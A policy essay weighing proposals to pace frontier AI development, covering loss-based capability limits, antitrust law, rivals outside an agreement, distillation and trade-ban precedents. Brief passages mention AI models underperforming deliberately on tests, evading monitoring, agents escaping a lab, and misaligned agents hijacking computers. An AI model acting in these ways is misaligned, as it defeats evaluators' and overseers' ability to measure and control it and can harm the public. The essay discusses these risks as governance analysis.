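Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 2.83, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave all four tokens a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Because a lower loss means a stronger model, a limit on capability would be a loss that developers promise not to go below.

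OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can meet a concrete goal in monitoring AI. One such goal might be a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes as it works.

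Anthropic's chief science officer answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but objected to basing a limit on loss alone. His main complaint was that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and learns from rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the exchange, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

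| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had already conceded that loss leaves out gains made after pretraining, and those gains are large. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

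Kaplan also thinks the loss is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a developer could adjust its training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so escape the limit while giving up almost nothing. The way a model divides text can also change the result. Suppose one model treats a long word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.125, for a loss of 2.08. Another splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the second has a loss per token of only 0.69. Measuring loss per character would fix this distortion, but not the others.

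Finally, he objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on loss could then make models less safe even if every company obeyed it.

An examiner can check a bank's capital ratio, but perplexity is harder to verify. OpenAI used its own internal code to measure the prediction losses it published, and rivals and regulators can't use that code. An independent evaluator could run the same secret test on every company's model, though that would not prevent deliberate underperformance. A capital ratio also measures a bank's protection, and even a bank that overstates the ratio has some. Perplexity is only a rough sign of how powerful a model is, so it is more like a measure of the risks on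 a bank's balance sheet.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Like Basel III's leverage ratio, the extra measures would make gaming harder. This seems the better approach, but someone would have to decide what to do when the measures conflict, and the companies have not agreed on who.

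### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, including price-fixing and bare agreements to cut output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could count as a restriction of output. A promise to slow development together would be far riskier than joint safety research in which every company kept its own timetable.

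An agreement meant to improve safety may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Private plaintiffs can also claim three times their losses. According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, an antitrust suit named Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google as defendants on September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay. Even if nobody sued over an illegal agreement, courts would not enforce it, so a company that kept its side could not get a court order against one that cheated.

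European law raises the same problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit technical development, and voids those it prohibits. It allows exceptions where consumers share in the benefits and the restriction goes no further than necessary. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* describes carmakers that worked together on cleaner exhausts, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about $1 billion for it. AI companies would have a stronger case, because they would be holding back a danger rather than a benefit, but they would have to make it in Brussels even if Congress had exempted them at home.

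The existing American antitrust safe harbours were not designed for pacing. PolicyRisk's *Cooperative Research Program & Joint Venture Antitrust Rules* explains that, under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and participants that notify the government are liable only for actual damages. Just Security argues that AI safety work moves too fast for the formal contracts that such notifications rely on, and that official opinions on a planned collaboration often take months.

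In 2000, the antitrust agencies issued guidelines that presumed a collaboration was lawful if it and its participants held no more than 20% of the affected market. They withdrew the guidelines in late 2024. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) supports restoring that presumption. Bringing back the guidelines would do little to reassure the frontier developers, whose combined share is far above 20%. A separate 2014 policy statement covers the exchange of technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* presents it as a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but expresses doubt that it covers coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

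Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption. The exemption could include a safeguard like the one in a draft AI amendment that the House Rules Committee posted in June 2026. Companies would lose their protection if the attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that they were acting in bad faith. Congress could instead let a regulator set the limit and order every company to obey it. The companies would then be following the law rather than agreeing with one another, which would remove most of the antitrust problem in the United States.

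### The charge that this is a cartel

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called the request "moat-digging" because he thinks regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from new competitors. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called it a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are outside the administration, similarly call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

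The suspicion is reasonable, because if the leaders all slow down by the same amount, they keep their positions, save money on research and can sell existing models for longer. They would also write the standards that a newcomer had to meet. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that leaked in October, added to the suspicion. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei has since said that federal rules should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further.

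David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, replies that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end. He believes the existing doctrine of "ancillary restraints" protects such an agreement. The doctrine allows a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project, such as a shared safety test that delays a release. It would less clearly protect an agreement whose main purpose was delay. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have limited their options by asking for a slowdown, when they could have asked to develop safety protocols together and let slower releases follow.

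Officials of both parties have said that the companies need no antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. This addresses the companies' concerns about sharing test methods or warnings about dangerous behaviour, but it gives them little assurance about a common speed limit. The objection that an exemption would permit a cartel is strongest if the companies can choose that limit in private. It is much weaker if a public agency sets the limit, publishes its reasons and applies it to everyone, although the companies would still lobby over the number.

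### What binds today, and what needs a statute

Some state law already applies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' capabilities and risks. California also requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company wrote a separate, weaker framework for this purpose, with no binding provisions on its internal use of models.

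The law's threshold may also be out of date. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, so a rule meant for the most capable models could fail to cover many of them.

American developers that offer their most capable models in Europe must also report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the duty's scope uncertain and notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. Under securities law, a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic mentioned its training delay in the prospectus for its share sale, which gives investors some assurance that the delay was real but doesn't oblige the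 company to delay again.

Reputation would also give the companies some reason to comply. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Lenders put similar pressure on banks by favouring those that are well capitalised. This pressure works best on practices that outsiders can see, and much less well on a training run inside a closed data centre.

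No law prevents a company from dropping its other promises, including the accord's audits, the embedded evaluators and the 14-day wait. When Anthropic revised its main safety policy in 2026, it gave up a commitment to withhold potentially unsafe models even if a competitor had already released one, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic cited competition as the reason, and a signatory could do the same to leave a pacing agreement.

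Congress would have to pass a statute to make tests before release compulsory and to create a power to stop a dangerous model. It would also have to give evaluators a legal right of entry and a regulator the power to limit training. The president's executive order of June 2026 only invites developers to give the government early access, for up to 30 days, and rules out any licensing scheme, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. In October the administration's AI task force began considering a legal duty to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, but that would be a much smaller step.

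A badly written statute could leave the companies almost as free as they are now. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises one proposed framework in which the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, must evaluate every frontier model but cannot block its release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. A regulator with enough staff and the power to block releases would have a manageable job, since the United States has about five frontier developers, far fewer than the banks that American supervisors already examine.

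## How much can a competitor outside the agreement undo?

An outsider can undo most of a long slowdown and part of a short one, but very little of the protection signatories get from safer practices in their own labs. How much it can undo depends mainly on how far behind it starts and how much of its progress comes from copying the signatories. On most measures in 2026, Chinese developers trailed American ones by about four to eight months. Without copying, they might have trailed by twice as much.

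### How outsiders weaken an agreement

The most obvious danger is that signatories slow down and an outsider overtakes them. If the outsider reaches the most dangerous capabilities first, the world depends on that developer's precautions. Amodei therefore thinks companies in democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian infers from the range of American policies against Chinese AI progress that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If that attitude persists, signatories could keep extending their lead without ever feeling safe enough to slow down.

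An outsider can also take customers. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But closed models took 96% of the revenue on the marketplace between May and September 2025. The periods differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that cheap open-weight models attract far more use than revenue. Even so, holding a model back can help competitors catch up. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's admission that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by withholding its Mythos model between February and June 2026.

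There is little sign that staff would leave for China. Qian reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs also pay about an eighth as much as American ones. A researcher frustrated by a slowdown seems more likely to join an American company that hasn't signed the agreement, and Congress could bring that company under the same rules.

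Finally, an outsider's own model can cause the harm the agreement was meant to prevent, even if better models exist elsewhere. For example, it might be good enough for a serious cyberattack.

### Why signatories cut corners when a rival is close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

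If everyone knows how capable everyone else is, the most capable team wins. How safely it wins depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, the leader's safety minus its lead. Its expected payoff would then also be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s* × (1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can raise its safety until these two payoffs are equal, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

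The formula can also show roughly how much an agreement that some competitors don't join would reduce risk, though Armstrong and colleagues don't apply it this way. Suppose two American companies are 0.05 apart, a Chinese company is 0.3 behind the leader, and enmity is 1. While the Americans race each other, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.05. If they accept a binding common standard and act as one team, their nearest rival is the Chinese company, and safety can rise to 0.3. The risk of disaster then falls from 95% to 70%. This is a real gain, but the Chinese company's distance behind the leader limits it.

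Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger in their model is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Basel-style disclosure could therefore make a race worse, because published test scores could show a leader that its rival is close. But signatories can't check one another without some disclosure, and the model leaves out agreements that depend on such checks. It also assumes a single finish line and no copying between teams, so it is a better guide to incentives than to the size of the risk.

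The economist Scott Barrett studied a related problem in environmental treaties, where no authority can force a country to stay. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he considered an agreement stable if no signatory could do better by leaving and no outsider could do better by joining.

Suppose there are ten equal countries, and each one that practices restraint loses 10 points but gives every country, including itself, 4 points. If three sign, each gains 12 − 10 = 2. If one then left, the other two would each lose 10 points and get back only 8, so they would abandon restraint too, and the one that left would lose its gain. The three therefore stay. A fourth country already gets 12 points without restraint and would end up with 16 − 10 = 6 by joining, so it stays out. The agreement stops at three members, although each country would gain 30 if all ten took part.

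If the benefit is only 1.1, restraint is worthwhile only if all ten countries take part, and each then gains 11 − 10 = 1. Nobody leaves, because the other nine would stop too. Large agreements tend to hold only where the gains are small. When the gains are large, the remaining members carry on after one leaves, so a country loses almost nothing by leaving.

A pacing agreement on AI differs from a climate treaty in two important ways. A country outside a climate treaty enjoys the cleaner air, but a country outside a pacing agreement can also use the time to overtake the others, so the temptation to leave is greater. On the other hand, very few countries can train frontier models. Suppose there are two, and each loses 10 by holding back but provides a benefit of 6 to itself and 6 to the other. If both hold back, each gains 2 overall. If one leaves and the other then does too, both end up with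 0, so neither gains by leaving. By this logic, an agreement between the United States and China could be stable even with high stakes, provided each could detect the other's cheating. A group of democracies that slowed down without China couldn't threaten to leave if China broke its promise, because China would have made none.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter calling for tools to slow AI development, 1,386 employees of the leading developers wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

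### What a slowdown does to a lead

A lead can shrink quickly during a slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that signatories are 8 months ahead, measured in months of progress at the normal pace, and they halve their pace for 12 months. Their lead shrinks by the difference between the two sides' paces multiplied by the length of the slowdown.

If the outsider learns from the leaders, it slows down when they do. Suppose its pace is 0.6 + 0.4 × the leaders' pace. If the leaders slow from the normal pace of 1 to 0.5, the outsider slows from 1 to 0.8.

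| Outsider's pace | Lead after 12 months | When the lead would disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (learns nothing from the leaders) | 8 − 0.5 × 12 = 2 months | After 16 months |
| 0.8 (learns from the leaders) | 8 − 0.3 × 12 = 4.4 months | After about 27 months |

A year at half pace delays any given capability by only six months, because signatories still make six months of progress. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Gaining an extra year would take 24 months at half pace. An outsider at full pace would overtake the signatories after 16 months, and one that learned from the signatories would finish the 24 months less than a month behind them. Gaining two extra years would take 48 months, and either outsider would overtake the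 signatories in that time.

The calculation assumes that both sides keep a steady pace. If AI increasingly speeds up AI research, the side with the best models may pull ahead by more each month, and a pause could set signatories back more than the table shows.

### How far behind are the outsiders?

A gap of eight months is close to some official estimates and longer than others. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI (2026) found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most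 of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, found shorter gaps. For each open-weight model, Raschka measures the time between a closed model first reaching the same score on a fixed index and the release of the open model's weights. The gap is two to six months for most open-weight models, according to the Japanese summary in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. The open-weight models also include an American one, Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind.

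The gap is also smallest on release day and grows by a day every day until the next release. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro also looks weaker on a broader index from the company whose scores Raschka uses. In November it scored 47 on that index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

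The American lead may also be longer than the gap between release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch AI's figure of about seven months for the average gap. It then adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap is the one that matters for a pause, and it is harder to estimate. For example, a follower that is 8 months behind but moves at 0.8 of the leader's old pace needs 10 months to reach the leader's present level.

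The result of the illustration depends heavily on the starting gap. If signatories began with a four-month lead, a year at half pace would leave them two months behind an outsider moving at full pace, and less than two weeks ahead of an outsider that learned from them. Planning on the full eight months would be rash, particularly for skills such as coding, where the gap seems to be smallest.

### Would a slower leader slow its followers?

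ChinaTalk argues that slowing American AI developers would also slow Chinese ones, and that the United States could therefore regulate on its own without losing its lead. The article compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to escape the wind. They benefit from American work through distillation, reading American research, theft and leaks. The leading American labs also pay a premium for the newest training data and practice tasks, which Chinese developers can often buy far more cheaply some months later.

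In the main estimate, by the American think tank Institute for Progress, the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should put them around 13 months ahead. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, distillation helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips would.

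The scale of the copying makes such an effect believable. Five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The same article describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

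These figures allow a rough check on the 0.4 in the illustration. If copying always closes half of the gap that would otherwise exist, half of a follower's pace depends on the leader's, so the follower moves at 0.5 + 0.5 × the leader's pace. When signatories halve their pace, the follower drops to 0.75, and a lead of 8 months shrinks to 5. So 0.4 is slightly cautious if the estimate is right. But the institute had little evidence for calibrating the estimate, and nobody has yet observed how followers respond when leaders deliberately slow down.

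The 16-fold advantage also helps estimate how much a cap on compute would shorten the lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so if the whole advantage accounts for 13 months of lead, each doubling accounts for a little over three. Signatories that gave up half their compute would eventually lose about three months. This supports ChinaTalk's view that limits on compute would reduce the American lead without eliminating it, at least if the cap stayed at half.

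Chinese developers also do a good deal of original work. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in written testimony that distillation (training on another model's output) improves models only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. A follower with few chips can keep up by inventing better methods faster, reproducing the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Epoch AI argues that only faster invention gives it a chance to overtake them.

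ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned the company's AI division from distilling other firms' models, partly because he thought copying could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. If American progress slowed, other Chinese labs would have less to copy and more reason to follow ByteDance. Over a long slowdown, they could come to rely less on copying, so the slowdown would hold them back less.

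American companies are trying to end that dependence sooner. ChinaTalk reports that, by Anthropic's own early estimate, new defences have cut the data distillers harvest from the company by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning protects coding skills less well, because customers can still see which files an AI agent edits and which tests it runs, and distillers can train on those actions.

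Blocking distillation would lengthen the lead, but a slowdown would no longer hold the follower back. If the follower can copy through distillation, a year at half pace would cut a 6.5-month lead to about 3.5 months. If it can't, the lead could eventually grow to 13 months, and the same slowdown would cut it to 7. Signatories would still be better off without copying, even though each month of restraint would shorten their lead by twice as much.

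Delaying the public release of finished models deprives distillers of new material. ChinaTalk suggests that if copying is worth about six months of progress to Chinese labs, an extra six months before release might leave the competitive balance roughly unchanged. The delay gives signatories more time for tests, but it isn't pacing, because work continues inside the companies.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in late 2025 that safety regulation costs far too little to decide the race, and that still seems right for modest rules such as testing and reporting. The argument also looks reasonable for a slowdown of about a year if the lead really is seven or eight months, but it fails for a much longer one. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part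 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No estimate of the American lead comes close to that, so on this view some agreement with China is probably unavoidable.

### Why a six-week delay gained two or three days

A company can delay a large project without slowing down much. In Lifland's modelling, Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

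The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Amodei says smaller-scale work will go on and make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models, then use the improved methods when they start the delayed run.

Pretraining also uses a much smaller share of compute than it did. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while later training, which includes reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to a projected 55%.

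Lifland expects a larger effect from making companies wait before they use a new model to improve the next one. Such a wait does more than the pretraining delay because it applies to every new model and interrupts the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. If a 14-day wait applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the median delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. All of these estimates come from one group's model and have wide ranges.

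Anthropic's six-week delay lets outsiders close almost none of the lead, but it also gains very little time. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would gain much more time and probably would not use up an eight-month lead, even if an outsider kept its full pace. If the lead is only four months, the longer delays in Lifland's estimate could use up all of it.

### Which risks need the outsiders

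Rules against accidents in signatories' own labs, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, work even if no one else adopts them. They also cover the most capable models, since the signatories have those models. An outsider can weaken this protection only indirectly, by making signatories so worried about losing their lead that they drop the rules.

Misuse is different, because an attacker can pick whichever capable model has the fewest safeguards. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a lead in capability gives some protection, but not for long. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models, with their safeguards switched off, did so for an average of 20 flaws. In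 a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would have been harder to attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that three months later another Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, cheaply turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. The tests aren't directly comparable, because a published fix shows an attacker where to look. Still, they suggest that requiring signatories to withhold a dangerous skill gives defenders months to prepare before an outsider might publish a model that has it.

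The same is true of losing control of an AI system. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right and Chinese developers stay about half a year behind, one of their systems could do the same by early 2028 at the latest. Strict containment at Anthropic or OpenAI would not keep that system in its lab. Every developer that reaches the dangerous level adds to this risk, whereas in the race model only the winner's safety matters.

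If signatories publish their methods for containing and monitoring agents, an outsider could copy them at little cost, which could reduce this part of the gap. The outsider also has its own reasons to keep its agents from escaping. Shared methods would do less against the misuse of open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards with further training.

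## Could closing markets bring outside developers under the rules?

Closing markets could bring an outside developer under the rules if it earns a lot from selling AI services abroad. A group of countries with large markets would admit only products that meet its standard, so outsiders would have to comply to sell there, even if they haven't signed the agreement. Bank supervisors use the same power when they refuse entry to a foreign bank. Closing markets would put much less pressure on a developer that gives its models away or relies on its home market.

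Suppose a Chinese developer could make a profit of $40 million a year in the group's markets, before the $25 million cost of meeting the standard. It would gain $15 million by complying. If it could make only $10 million there, it would do better to leave those markets. If more countries then joined the group and raised the figure to $30 million, complying would be profitable again. Each new member increases the profit that outside developers give up by not complying.

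The calculation changes if the developer can make two versions of its product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for companies following strict European rules worldwide because separate versions would cost more. An AI developer could easily give customers abroad a version that filters out questions about weapons and leave the filter out at home. Rules on model training would be harder to confine to exports, because both versions would normally come from the same training run.

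### What a place on the list costs a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, pressures outsiders mostly without formal bans. It reviews countries' defences against money laundering and terrorist financing. A country with serious weaknesses that agrees to fix them goes on the "grey list", and one that doesn't cooperate can go on the blacklist. For blacklisted countries, the Task Force calls on governments to impose extra checks and countermeasures, which can end some business with them. Grey-listing carries no such restrictions. But banks face penalties at home for handling dirty money, so they treat transactions with a grey-listed country as riskier, and some drop customers there to save the cost of checking them.

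Many governments changed their laws in response. Global lists of this kind began in 2000, and *Globalization, Terrorist Finance, and Global Conflict* (2002) reports that most of the nearly twenty jurisdictions threatened in the first two years passed new laws against money laundering. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing led international banks to move money out of the listed countries and significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism.

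Economists disagree about how much listing reduces capital inflows. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies and estimated an average fall of 7.6% of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated a fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also found that only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

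Some earlier studies found that listing had little or no effect. This may be partly because banks adjust during a review, which makes the change on the day of listing look smaller. Governments may also pass laws because they fear being listed, however much harm listing would actually do. New laws are better evidence that governments comply with the rules than that the rules work. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not show whether listing reduces money laundering.

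The Task Force's record is less encouraging for a target as powerful as China. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their analysis, partly because of its size, so their estimate doesn't apply to it. Important countries also get political protection. In 2019 EU member governments unanimously rejected the European Commission's own proposed blacklist, which included Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine had asked it to.

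### A trade ban that hardly had to be used

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, relied on a formal ban on trade with non-members. It required members to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics factories. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting to them by January 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

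These measures made joining worthwhile even for a country that cared little about the ozone layer. A member could phase out CFCs gradually, while a non-member that relied on imports would lose its supply at once and could no longer sell the listed products to members. South Korea, which joined in 1992, could probably have made all the CFCs it needed. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets.

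Despite the threat, India and China made it clear that they would join only if richer countries helped pay for the change. The members set up a fund with $160 million for 1991–93 and added $80 million to cover the two countries. Developing countries also got an extra ten years to comply. The OECD concludes that the money was critical for bringing in India and China, and that the trade measures then made membership attractive to practically everyone else because the market outside the treaty had become so small.

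By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty, leaving almost none for the bans to apply to. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the threat worked because it was credible. Shutting out non-members' goods also kept CFC production from moving abroad, so members had their own reason to carry out the threat. Barrett doubts that this would work as well elsewhere. Harsh penalties are often less credible because they also hurt the countries that impose them, and a penalty that looks unfair can start a trade war.

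Non-members of the treaty could escape the bans by showing that they followed its rules anyway. An AI agreement could copy this by admitting a Chinese developer that met the standard, even if Beijing refused to sign. The treaty's members also planned to ban products that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, then dropped the plan. A circuit board that a factory had cleaned with CFCs might carry no trace of them, and experts advised in 1993 that testing for traces would cost far more than it was worth. A customs officer would have the same trouble telling whether engineers had used an unapproved AI model to help write a car's software.

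### What the AI proposals would ask of a Chinese developer

The European Union's AI Act already covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market.

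Other proposals would go further or cover more countries. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes eventually requiring frontier models to pass a standards body's tests before deployment in the United States. He says the rule could apply to models regardless of their origin. Altman prefers a US-led forum that would share the technology with countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

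Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries other than the two AI superpowers to use their combined markets as leverage. Their October commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), names India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as candidates. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose a new international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, as the FATF in effect does, rather than companies or models.

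| Proposal | What it would ask | What refusal would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The developer submits each frontier model for testing and, later, must pass | Deployment in the United States |
| Altman's forum | The developer, or its government, follows the forum's safety standards | Access to American models and members' markets |
| LaForge and Orr's pooled market | The developer passes tests before release and accepts independent audits | Sales in the participating countries |
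| Trager and colleagues' certification | Beijing adopts and enforces the common standards | Exports of goods that rely on Chinese AI, and possibly imports of chips |

Hassabis's proposal is the most direct, but its definition of a frontier model could exempt Chinese developers. The standards body would regularly raise its thresholds as the best models improved, and any model below the thresholds would be exempt. A model six months behind the leaders might then need no test, even if it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. A fixed threshold for each dangerous skill would close this loophole, but the number of models to test would keep growing.

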